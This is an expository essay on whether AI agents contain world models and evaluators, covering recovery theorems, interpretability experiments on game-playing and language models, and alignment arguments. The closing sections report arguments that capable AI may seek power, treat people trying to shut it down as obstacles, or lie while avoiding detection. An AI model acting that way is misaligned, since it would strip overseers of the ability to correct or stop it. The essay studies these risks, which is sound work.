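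However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used the estimates to choose its bets. The recovery procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can find an existing model, even in an agent with serious failings. It gives no evidence that an agent trained without a model would develop one, a claim supported only by the proof.

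### Random choices and hidden states

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the observer finds the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to take the first bet than the second. This requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every pair of bets would always succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

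The extension to hidden states has an odd consequence. The theorem holds even if all five cells look identical and the robot can never tell where it is, so a robot that does well enough on the bets must still have information about what happens when it goes right from cell 3. The bets have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually make its ten attempts from cell 3 and win as often as one that can tell the cells apart. It may not be able to tell that it has won. Cifuentes explains that only the choice of bet at the start requires any knowledge.

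He suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to finish quickly. It certainly fails if we state the goals in terms of what the robot observes. When every cell looks the same, a robot can do as well as possible on such goals without knowing any of the probabilities.

The goals in the original theorem's proof are about odds, so an agent can do well on them by comparing odds correctly, without being good at finding its way around. The theorem also applies to an agent with the broader ability that "general" in the paper's title may suggest, because an agent that can achieve every goal up to some depth must be good at these goals too.

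Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. The agent can bet on either r successes in a row, with probability pʳ, or s failures in a row, with probability (1 − p)ˢ. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

### An agent with only one goal

Most systems that people build don't accept thousands of different goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) therefore consider a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. They ask how much an observer who knew nothing about the environment would learn about it from that policy.

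The answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. It doesn't depend on the reward function, as long as some states bring more reward than others. The answer is also the same whether rewards are added up over a fixed period, count for less the later they come, or are averaged over time.

The proof relies on a symmetry. There are mⁿ policies that depend only on the current state. For any two of them, we can turn an environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is optimal by swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation, so learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ.

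In the five-cell corridor with three actions, this comes to 5 log₂ 3, or about 7.9 bits, enough to pick out one of 243 possibilities. A full description of the environment takes 60 independent probabilities, so the optimal policy for one goal gives only a small part of that information. Richens and colleagues' result is very different because it involves a range of goals.

Specifying any policy for this corridor takes 7.9 bits, even one chosen by rolling dice. The dice-rolled policy gives no information about the corridor. An observer learns about the environment from the fact that a policy is optimal there, and she needs some other reason to believe that it is. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a world model inside the agent would take.

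### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues write that general agents contain world models. *General agents need world models*, another version of the same paper, uses "are" instead of "contain" in the corresponding sentence. The verb matters because the proof uses only the agent's policy, so it applies equally to any system with the same policy.

A fairly small lookup table can do so. The corridor has 60 combinations of a starting cell, an action and a different final cell. With ten attempts and values of k from 1 to 10, each combination has ten pairs of bets, which makes 600 goals. For each goal, the table needs one row for the opening move and one row per cell for the later moves, or six rows in all. The five later rows send the robot to the combination's starting cell and make it take the action there. A table with 3,600 rows can therefore achieve all 600 goals as often as any agent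 could. The theorem's proof requires competence only on goals like these, so the procedure recovers all 60 probabilities from the table, at least approximately.

In one sense the table does contain this information. For going right from cell 3, the ten opening moves are "left" six times and then "right" four times, and the point where they change gives the probability of 0.7. But the rest of the table doesn't depend on these ten rows. If someone edited them so that the change came at 2, the robot would bet as if the motor nearly always failed in cell 3, yet it would still go right through cell 3 whenever another goal required it to reach cell 5. By the causal criterion, a prediction should affect every choice that depends on it, so these rows are not a prediction that the robot uses.

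No physical system could store a table with a separate row for every goal. The number of goals of depth n grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^(n|S||A|), by Cifuentes's count, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For this small corridor and a depth of only 2, that number has more than 300 million digits. A system that handled every goal would therefore have to compute its answers by a method that needs less storage. This is a good practical reason to expect something other than a table inside a very general agent, but it isn't part of the proof and doesn't determine what the other method would be.

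A system's internal states don't appear in the recovery theorem, so the theorem places no restriction on how they relate to the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard's warning about loose translation maps therefore applies. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model. They have not proved that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

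### How the theorem differs from a triviality result

Even so, the theorem establishes more than the trivial construction, which gives every policy a world model and an evaluator, however badly it performs. The theorem's recovery procedure guarantees accurate probabilities only if the agent is competent. If a robot ignores the odds and always takes the first bet, the procedure stops at k = 1 and estimates the probability of reaching cell 4 as 0.1, when it is really 0.7. It would give the same estimate if the motor always worked or never did.

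The recovered model also has to match the real environment, whereas the environments in McGregor and colleagues' result can be purely imaginary. Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with an older theorem, in which Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function. They note that we may be able to attribute a world model to a robot that moves completely at random, but this doesn't mean the robot needed to learn one.

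The procedure is fixed in advance and is the same for every agent and environment. It involves little more than raising k until the agent changes its bet. Whoever wrote it knew nothing about this corridor, so it can't already contain the answers, as an unrestricted translation map can. When researchers train a probe on a network's activity, by contrast, they may be unsure whether the information was in the network or in the probe. Richens and colleagues count avoiding this uncertainty as an advantage of their approach.

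Their more ambitious criticism of intervention experiments is that requiring an agent to respond consistently when researchers edit its internal state is much the same as assuming that the agent has a causal model, so the argument risks being circular. That would be a serious problem for a proof that took consistency as a premise, but it is less of a problem for an experiment, where researchers test for consistency and the network may fail. System B, for example, does not respond sensibly to an edited prediction.

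The theorem does establish a limit on capability. Whoever filled in the 3,600-row table needed the transition probabilities, or something equivalent, to get the opening moves right. Any other route to the same performance, such as training a network, also requires that information. If an environment is too complicated or too changeable for anyone to learn how it works, no agent can reliably achieve long and varied goals in it, whatever the agent's design. Richens and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works by leaving out an explicit world model.

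This conclusion holds for tables, planners and networks. It may be all that matters for judging what a system could achieve, but finding the system's prediction of what will happen next, and correcting it or checking it for errors, requires knowing more. The recovery procedure can produce a usable model of the environment, but editing that model would not change the agent.

### The goal as an input

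None of this helps to show that a system has an evaluator, because the observer supplies the goal each time and the proof assumes that the agent tries to achieve it. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three problems. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal given an environment and a policy, and their procedure finds the environment from a policy and a goal.

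An observer who is wrong about the goal will also infer the wrong environment. Suppose a robot always takes the bet it is more likely to lose. When k is 1, it bets on reaching cell 4 at most once, so the procedure stops immediately and gives a probability of 0.1. An observer who knew the robot was trying to lose would look for the opposite change of bet and get 0.7. The choice at k = 1 fits both a robot that wants to lose and knows the odds, and one that wants to win but wrongly believes its motor hardly ever works. The choices at higher values of k rule out the mistaken belief, because no belief about the motor would make a robot that wants to win change from "at most k" to "more than k" as k rises. But all the choices also fit a robot that wants to win, knows the odds and always picks the worse bet, so Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between planners and rewards remains.

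In practice, we may have good reason to believe that an agent wants to achieve the goals it receives, for example if it regularly achieves them in cases where we already know the odds. But many worries about AI concern a system that pursues something other than what its users ask for. We cannot use the theorem to detect such a system, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at the goals it is given.

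### Agents somewhere in the history

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, the question behind Wentworth's conjecture about systems that steer the world. He defined an agent-like architecture roughly as a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He suggested that a giant lookup table that acts like an agent is not directly a counterexample, because perhaps the only way to produce one is to use such an architecture. The longer version of his conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

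System B fits the conjecture if someone filled in its ten rows by running System A. Rolling dice would produce the same table once in 59,049 attempts on average, so for a table this small the conjecture can only be a claim about what is likely. The third possibility covers a less direct way of producing the table. A short program could print all 59,049 tables, including System B, without any model of the corridor. But to pick out System B, someone would have to know which table takes the robot to the charger, or test tables until they found one that did.

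Garrabrant compares the claim he wants to establish with the idea that correlation does imply causation if we look widely enough for the cause. Two things may be correlated because of a third, or because of how someone selected the examples. Similarly, a table's apparent foresight may come from whoever wrote or selected it.

He called the question poorly specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms so that the conjecture would be true, useful and faithful to the original idea. If we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the conjecture is trivially true. It may also become trivial if we define the architecture too broadly, since almost any process that shapes a system to fit its surroundings could count as a search using a world model.

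Evolution is the hardest case to classify. The *Sphex* wasp does the same thing each time it meets the same stimulus, so it is much like a lookup table, but natural selection acted on many ancestral wasps and kept those whose behaviour worked. Garrabrant wants his definition to include evolution. He adds that agency may come in degrees, and that evolution alone may not produce much more than *Sphex*-like behaviour unless it first produces something that does its own searching.

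A trained neural network's causal history includes its training, which tries many settings of the weights and favours those that perform well. If that process counts as agent-like, the conjecture could hold even if the network itself were only a compressed table. A network that had learned to predict and rank outcomes itself could perform the same way, so we could not use the conjecture to determine which kind of network the training had produced.

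## What has been found in networks trained without a built-in planner

Researchers have looked inside networks that play games, predict orbits or write text but were not given a separate planner. In several of these networks, they have found internal states that represent future events, and editing those states changes what the network does. They have found much less evidence of a mechanism that ranks those events.

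### Networks that keep track of a state

An early and much-discussed experiment used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and other researchers trained a network on records of games until it could predict the next move, without ever giving it the board or the rules. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activity. When the researchers edited that activity to change a tile, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board.

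Later work complicated this result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that probes for the Othello board gave different results depending on whether the description of the board changed with whose turn it was. They also cite an analysis that found "bags of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, in an Othello network rather than a coherent model. A network's activity can still contain the state of the board even if hundreds of narrow rules put it there.

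Vafa and colleagues tested whether such a network would use the board when it learned something new. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of labelled games, and examined its answers for other games. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position, and often give different answers for games that lead to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained transformer. By this measure, learning Othello gave the network no advantage, although about 90 per cent of the moves it ranked first were legal.

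Different positions can allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such positions alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seem to have kept only as much information about the board as their training required.

In a negative result from the same research, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's answers did not follow this law. A program that searched for a formula to summarise them found a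 different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, which leaves out distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers.

The comparison is slightly unfair because a light planet's orbit depends on the mass of its sun and hardly at all on its own, so the network could not have worked out the planet's mass, which is one of the two in the formula. But it failed to learn how force changes with distance, even though it had enough information to do so. The test also measures what a network learns next, so it doesn't rule out that the network tracks positions and speeds in some form that doesn't carry over to new tasks.

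Vafa and colleagues also tested a line of five positions, where each step goes left, right or stays in place. This is the robot's corridor without the lamp and charger. Every network they trained learned to give only legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the two properties, while an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The type of network therefore affects whether it learns something reusable, even for a world this simple.

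### Routes in a box-pushing game

A planner needs a world model that represents both the present state and what its actions will lead to. The clearest evidence that a network can represent the second comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent built without an explicit world model. Its network applies the same three layers three times before every move, and its internal activity has the same layout as the grid. The researchers looked for two variables at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

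Probes using only the activity at a single square predicted both variables far better than probes using the raw picture of the level. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent were still working out the routes.

To edit the routes, they then built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, with the result for random patterns of similar size in brackets.

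| Layer edited | Long route for the agent | Long route for a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (33.7) | 56.2 (31.5) |
| 2 | 90.1 (29.8) | 72.7 (30.9) |
| 3 | 98.8 (27.8) | 80.6 (4.1) |

Results varied widely between random patterns, but the trained patterns did much better on average in every layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same type builds its routes. Its activity consists of 96 channels, each with one value for every square. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high value for a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate at which the agent solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels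 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a route in four stages:

1. Boxes, targets and the agent switch on path channels in the squares next to them.
2. The connections between channels extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
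4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

The connections in the second stage encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the transition function that a model-based system would use. They also work on levels unlike those in training. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of these connections by 1.4, and a table of memorised levels would not have included that level.

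### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. The network has no built-in planner, but its developers had trained it to imitate the results of the search.

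Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each has a winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. The network handles each square of the board separately, so they could replace the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the activity at the most important unrelated square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

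"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" also reports that one of the network's roughly 1.5 million connections of this kind carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection was enough to lower a 50 per cent probability of choosing the correct move to 18 per cent or less. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

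These figures describe hard puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly from position to position.

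The look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move but the final output was different. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, according to the same three kinds of test that Jenner and colleagues used. But the later layers shifted the output towards safer play, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

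An observer who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the training data on the same puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average, so the training objective doesn't explain the failure. They suggest that the network learned to play cautiously because caution usually works in ordinary games, and that it also does so in positions where caution loses.

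### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word or word-fragment at a time, plans ahead when it completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model's activity represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

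The edit changed the words in the middle of the line to suit the new ending, not just the last word. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt under study, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input. The rhymes show that a language model can plan for a word several steps ahead, but not how often it does so or whether it uses the same mechanism to plan anything else.

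### Verdicts under the three criteria

The table gives a verdict on whether each network has a world model.

| Network | Intentional stance | Causal | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Yes for legal moves, no for new tasks | Yes, for the current board | Doubtful |
| Orbits | Yes for positions, no for forces | Not tested | Evidence against |
| Sokoban | Yes | Yes, for routes and part of the effects of moves | Partly |
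| Chess | Usually, but not when safe habits win | Yes, in many hard puzzles | Not tested |
| Rhymes | Yes, for how the line ends | Yes, in the prompts studied | Not tested |

The worry about spurious features applies less to the causal results than to many others, because most of the edits were simple. Bush and colleagues added a fixed pattern at single squares, and Jenner and colleagues cut a single connection. Neither used a flexible translation map that could have produced the answers on its own.

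Evidence for modularity is the weakest, mainly because few experiments test for it. A swap test would keep the network's predictions and give it a different goal, such as pushing boxes into corners. The Sokoban edits changed the agent's route but not its goal. The agent's success on the larger grid does show that its knowledge of how boxes move works outside the levels it trained on, so Sokoban is rated "partly".

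### The search for an evaluator

Evidence about rankings is harder to find, even in the networks that plan. Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence of such evaluation consists of examples in which the agent seems to drop a blocked or inferior route for a better one.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the values in the path channels also serve as scores. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the higher value wins when routes compete. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. But the agent lost 0.1 of reward at every step in training, and the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and so get established first.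 No score contains this preference, so an experimenter could not change it by overwriting one. The same numbers also serve for both prediction and ranking, as a high value means both "the box will go this way" and "this way is good". The agent therefore has something that works like an evaluator, but an engineer could not easily separate it from the plan.

Leela's designers gave it an explicit evaluator, a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles where the network had dropped the winning move, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. These ratings influence the choice of move only when the search is running, so a system can contain an accurate evaluator that does not affect its behaviour.

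Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence from a language model in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, which of two tasks it would do, and used its choices to give each task a utility score. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activity at the end of each task's description. On tasks not used to train the probe, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the scores.

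The probe could have been detecting a task's topic rather than how much the model favoured it. To check, Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones when the model played its normal character, but 1.15 points above them when it played the evil one. A second probe, trained on a separate network that encodes only the content of the text, scored harmful tasks lower in both cases.

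They next steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activity over the words of one task and subtracting it over the words of the other. Within the range of strengths they report, the probability that the model chose the first task went from about 0.01, when they steered hardest against it, to about 0.99, when they steered hardest in its favour. Random directions of the same size had no effect. *The Value Axis* had found no such effect when experimenters raised the value of one option in the user's message, so the outcome evidently depends on the direction used.

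This comes close to passing the test for an evaluator, but some gaps remain:

- The score belongs to the description of a task, and nobody has shown that it ranks predicted outcomes. A model-free system that stores a value for each action would give a similar result.
- Pushing two options apart until the choice flips is a blunt test. A stricter one would use the fitted utilities to work out how large a push each pair of tasks should need.
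- Steering had the most effect at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the most readable score may not be the one that the choice depends on.

The preferences also depend on the character the model is playing. The same direction steered the choices of six other characters almost as well, and it made the evil character behave more wickedly in open conversation. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences underlying all the characters. If the model has an evaluator, a sentence in the prompt can change which options that evaluator rates highly.

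Other work uses the word "value" differently. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They then set to zero the 1 per cent of neurons in a layer that the probe relied on most. This reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference, and recall of facts hardly suffered in the layer where they checked it. So the model needs these neurons for reasoning. But removing any part that an answer depends on would lower accuracy, whether or not that part ranks anything, and Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. To test for ranking, researchers would have to raise the value of one line of reasoning and see whether the model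 followed it.

Probes for preference can also look more accurate than they are. Kirin (2026, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*) tried to predict from a model's activity which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 95.2 per cent accuracy. When Kirin retested the same readout with better controls, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent, against 50 for guessing. The probe predicted people's preferences, not the model's, but the same mistake could affect either kind of probe.

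The evidence is better for the world model than for the evaluator. Researchers have found predictions of specific future events in three quite different kinds of network, and when they edited those predictions, the networks' behaviour changed to match. For the evaluator, they have found one direction in a language model that controls its choices between tasks, and a set of scores in a Sokoban-playing network that they can't separate from its plan. This may be partly because predictions are easier to test. We can check a predicted chess move against the game, but we have no independent record of what a network values, only the choices that the evaluator is supposed to explain.

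### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

*llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, reads the evidence on language models very differently. Its author would have expected in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would pursue their goals ruthlessly, but thinks they mostly don't. The post's explanation is that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits, packed into the same neurons, each of which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. A quick, parallel process picks out the circuits that suit the problem, and training has made them able to work on each other's output. On this account, the model doesn't conduct a long search for the best plan.

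As support, the post says that models facing hard problems often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to form a complicated new one. It draws the hopeful conclusion that, if no single circuit is deep enough to scheme, developers could in principle make models safer by checking the circuits and weakening the bad ones. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

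Several replies accept the description but not the conclusions. One points out that people also rely mostly on shallow habits and have a small short-term memory, yet still pursue goals. Another argues that shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, so checking them one at a time may reveal little about what they do together. A third disputes the claim that a model can pass only about ten bits, a single token, from one step to the next. Later steps can also use internal activity from earlier positions, which carries far more information.

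The experiments on game-playing networks support the replies on one point. A limit on the number of steps restricts how far a network can look ahead in one pass, but it doesn't prevent the network from looking ahead. Leela's network represents moves several turns ahead with only 15 layers. The puzzles in which cautious habits override a correct calculation fit the post's account better, as do the Othello network's rules of thumb. A network can evidently contain both a real prediction and many habits that compete with it.

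The name "lookup table" also covers two different claims. Unlike System B, the circuits in the post compute their answers, so they could include circuits that predict and circuits that rank. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the term for the behavioural claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It suggests comparing chess with "chmess", a version with slightly different rules, whose rarity should hurt a language model's performance more than a person's. This test is useful if we decide beforehand what counts as similar. If we call two tasks similar whenever the model succeeds at both, the theory fits every possible result, just as the trivial evaluator fits every policy.

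According to the March post, long chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, might make the post's own argument moot. They let a model perform many more steps in sequence than one pass allows. A model could then write down a prediction, compare it with another and choose between them, even if no single pass did all three. To test such a system for a world model and an evaluator, researchers would have to edit the written reasoning as well as the network's activity, and check whether the final action changes to match.

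## Which criterion each alignment argument needs

Four common arguments hold that AI could be dangerous because it predicts and ranks outcomes. The same network can pass one criterion and fail another, so anyone who makes such an argument has to say which criterion they mean. We can test each argument by replacing "contains a world model and an evaluator" with one criterion at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The trivial decomposition supports none of the four, because even a robot that chooses its moves at random has one.

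### Must a very capable AI plan and evaluate?

Nobody builds a successful company by acting at random. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, builds an argument on this observation (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people):

1. Some future AI systems will do things like run an innovative company for years or found a new field of science, without human help.
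2. A system that acted at random would almost never manage this, so something must explain how these systems find the right actions.
3. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or it imitates people.
4. Imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know.
5. Therefore, a superintelligent AI would be a consequentialist.

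Byrnes adds that consequentialists are ruthless by default, because their search favours any action that achieves the objective. For example, "it's bad to lie" tends to become "it's bad to get caught lying".

Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned in a similar way in a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, a fellow AI safety researcher. A person put in two very different environments finds food in both. Yudkowsky infers that something in her must in effect be searching for movements that lead to food, even if the process only roughly resembles consequentialism.

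The conclusion is almost a restatement of the first premise if we use the intentional-stance criterion. If a system reliably builds companies, we can predict much of what it does by asking what would help those companies. But we could predict a good imitation of a company founder in the same way. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish consequentialism from imitation, and Byrnes's claim about ruthlessness depends on that distinction.

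The causal criterion preserves the distinction, at least in clear cases. If we overwrite a consequentialist's prediction of what an action will lead to, its choice should change. A simple imitator predicts what a person would do next, and may contain no prediction of what would happen afterwards. (A very good imitator might reproduce the person's planning too, and would then pass.)

Competence alone doesn't prove that a system meets the causal criterion, but a lookup table with the same competence would be impractically large. Yudkowsky points out that a rule book for getting results in a complicated world would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". His colleague Nate Soares makes the same point about research. If a scientist plans 20 experiments, each with ten possible results, a plan that settled every later step in advance would have 10²⁰ branches.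 Waiting for each result and then thinking about it takes much less work.

A very capable system therefore probably uses some more compact method. Predicting and ranking is one such method, but the argument doesn't show that it is the only one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports only the world model part, because it takes the goal as given. One critic of Yudkowsky's view thinks that in practice systems can gain better world models without gaining an evaluator, since machine learning has steadily improved the models with no sign of a trend towards consequentialism.

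The modularity criterion makes the conclusion too strong, because the premises don't imply that an engineer could change the system's predictions and rankings separately. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* describes the kind of AI that worries him most as a future form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. It compares this AI to MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, more than to a language model. Such a system would have separate parts by design. But an argument that relied on that design would be a forecast about which kind of AI will succeed, and would not apply to very capable AI in general.

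Byrnes tries to avoid this dependence. He expects that either language models will remain imitators and another kind of AI will overtake them, or someone will find a way to make language models consequentialist. Some readers doubted that imitation is so limited, since a perfect imitator of people would also invent things. In reply, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent writing, science and industry without textbooks, as humanity did, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. Byrnes thinks this mechanism would have to judge ideas by their results, and that its influence would gradually replace what the models had learned from people.

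His critic answered that people in the box would also judge ideas by results, and their social instincts would keep them from being ruthless. This is a strong objection to the claim about ruthlessness, but it doesn't refute the conclusion about consequentialism. That conclusion may not hold for any one model, though, because the mechanism that selects ideas might consist of many models, their notes and the tests they run. The box as a whole could then pass the causal test even if no single model in it did.

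Current systems are also hard to classify. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the interviewer is surprised that a coding agent had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. He and Byrnes discuss the idea that training after the imitation stage adds a "thin layer" of consequentialism. Researchers could use the causal criterion to make this idea more exact, by measuring what share of a model's choices change when they overwrite its predictions and whether further training raises that share.

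Without such a measure, the two sides can't settle a bet. One critic of Soares gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a bookstore. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. But he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way the other side would accept, and another reader thought the disagreement was almost entirely about that definition.

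### Power as a means

Suppose that some systems do plan and evaluate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that they may then try to gain power over people. His full argument has six premises and ends with humanity permanently losing control to AI. He put the probability of this by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at over 10 per cent a year later. The part that depends on a world model and an evaluator goes roughly like this:

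1. A system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives and using models of the world.
2. Its models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power.
3. On some inputs, it plans in pursuit of objectives that its designers did not intend.
4. Power is useful for almost any objective.
5. Therefore, we should expect the system by default to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs.

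Power here includes money, computing resources, influence over people, and the system's continued operation, since the system can do little once someone switches it off.

Carlsmith calls the first premise "agentic planning". It requires a system to do something "close enough" to choosing actions by their modelled outcomes that we can justifiably predict its behaviour on that basis. The system doesn't need an explicitly represented objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. It also doesn't need to plan all the time, and its parts don't have to be planners themselves. MuZero qualifies, but thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random do not. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, because its long and flexible strategies do not show how far it represents their consequences.

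Soares proposed a simpler behavioural standard in 2023, under which a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks that the ability to do long, difficult tasks is almost the same as wanting in this sense, because a system that changed its target at every surprise would rarely finish anything. He warns that a system that wants things in this sense would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

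Neither standard requires a particular mechanism, but they can classify the same system differently. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees on cold nights and when someone opens a window. Soares allows for degrees of wanting, so by his standard the thermostat wants this outcome slightly, whereas Carlsmith excludes it. But the thermostat will never stop anyone from unplugging it, so arguments about power-seeking depend on which obstacles a system can get around.

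Suppose the corridor robot has learned to get past boxes, closed doors and wet floors, and someone now reaches for its off switch. If its ability to reroute extends reliably to obstacles of this kind, it will try to stop them. This is true whether the robot makes predictions or looks up its actions in an enormous table, so the conclusion needs no claim about the robot's internals.

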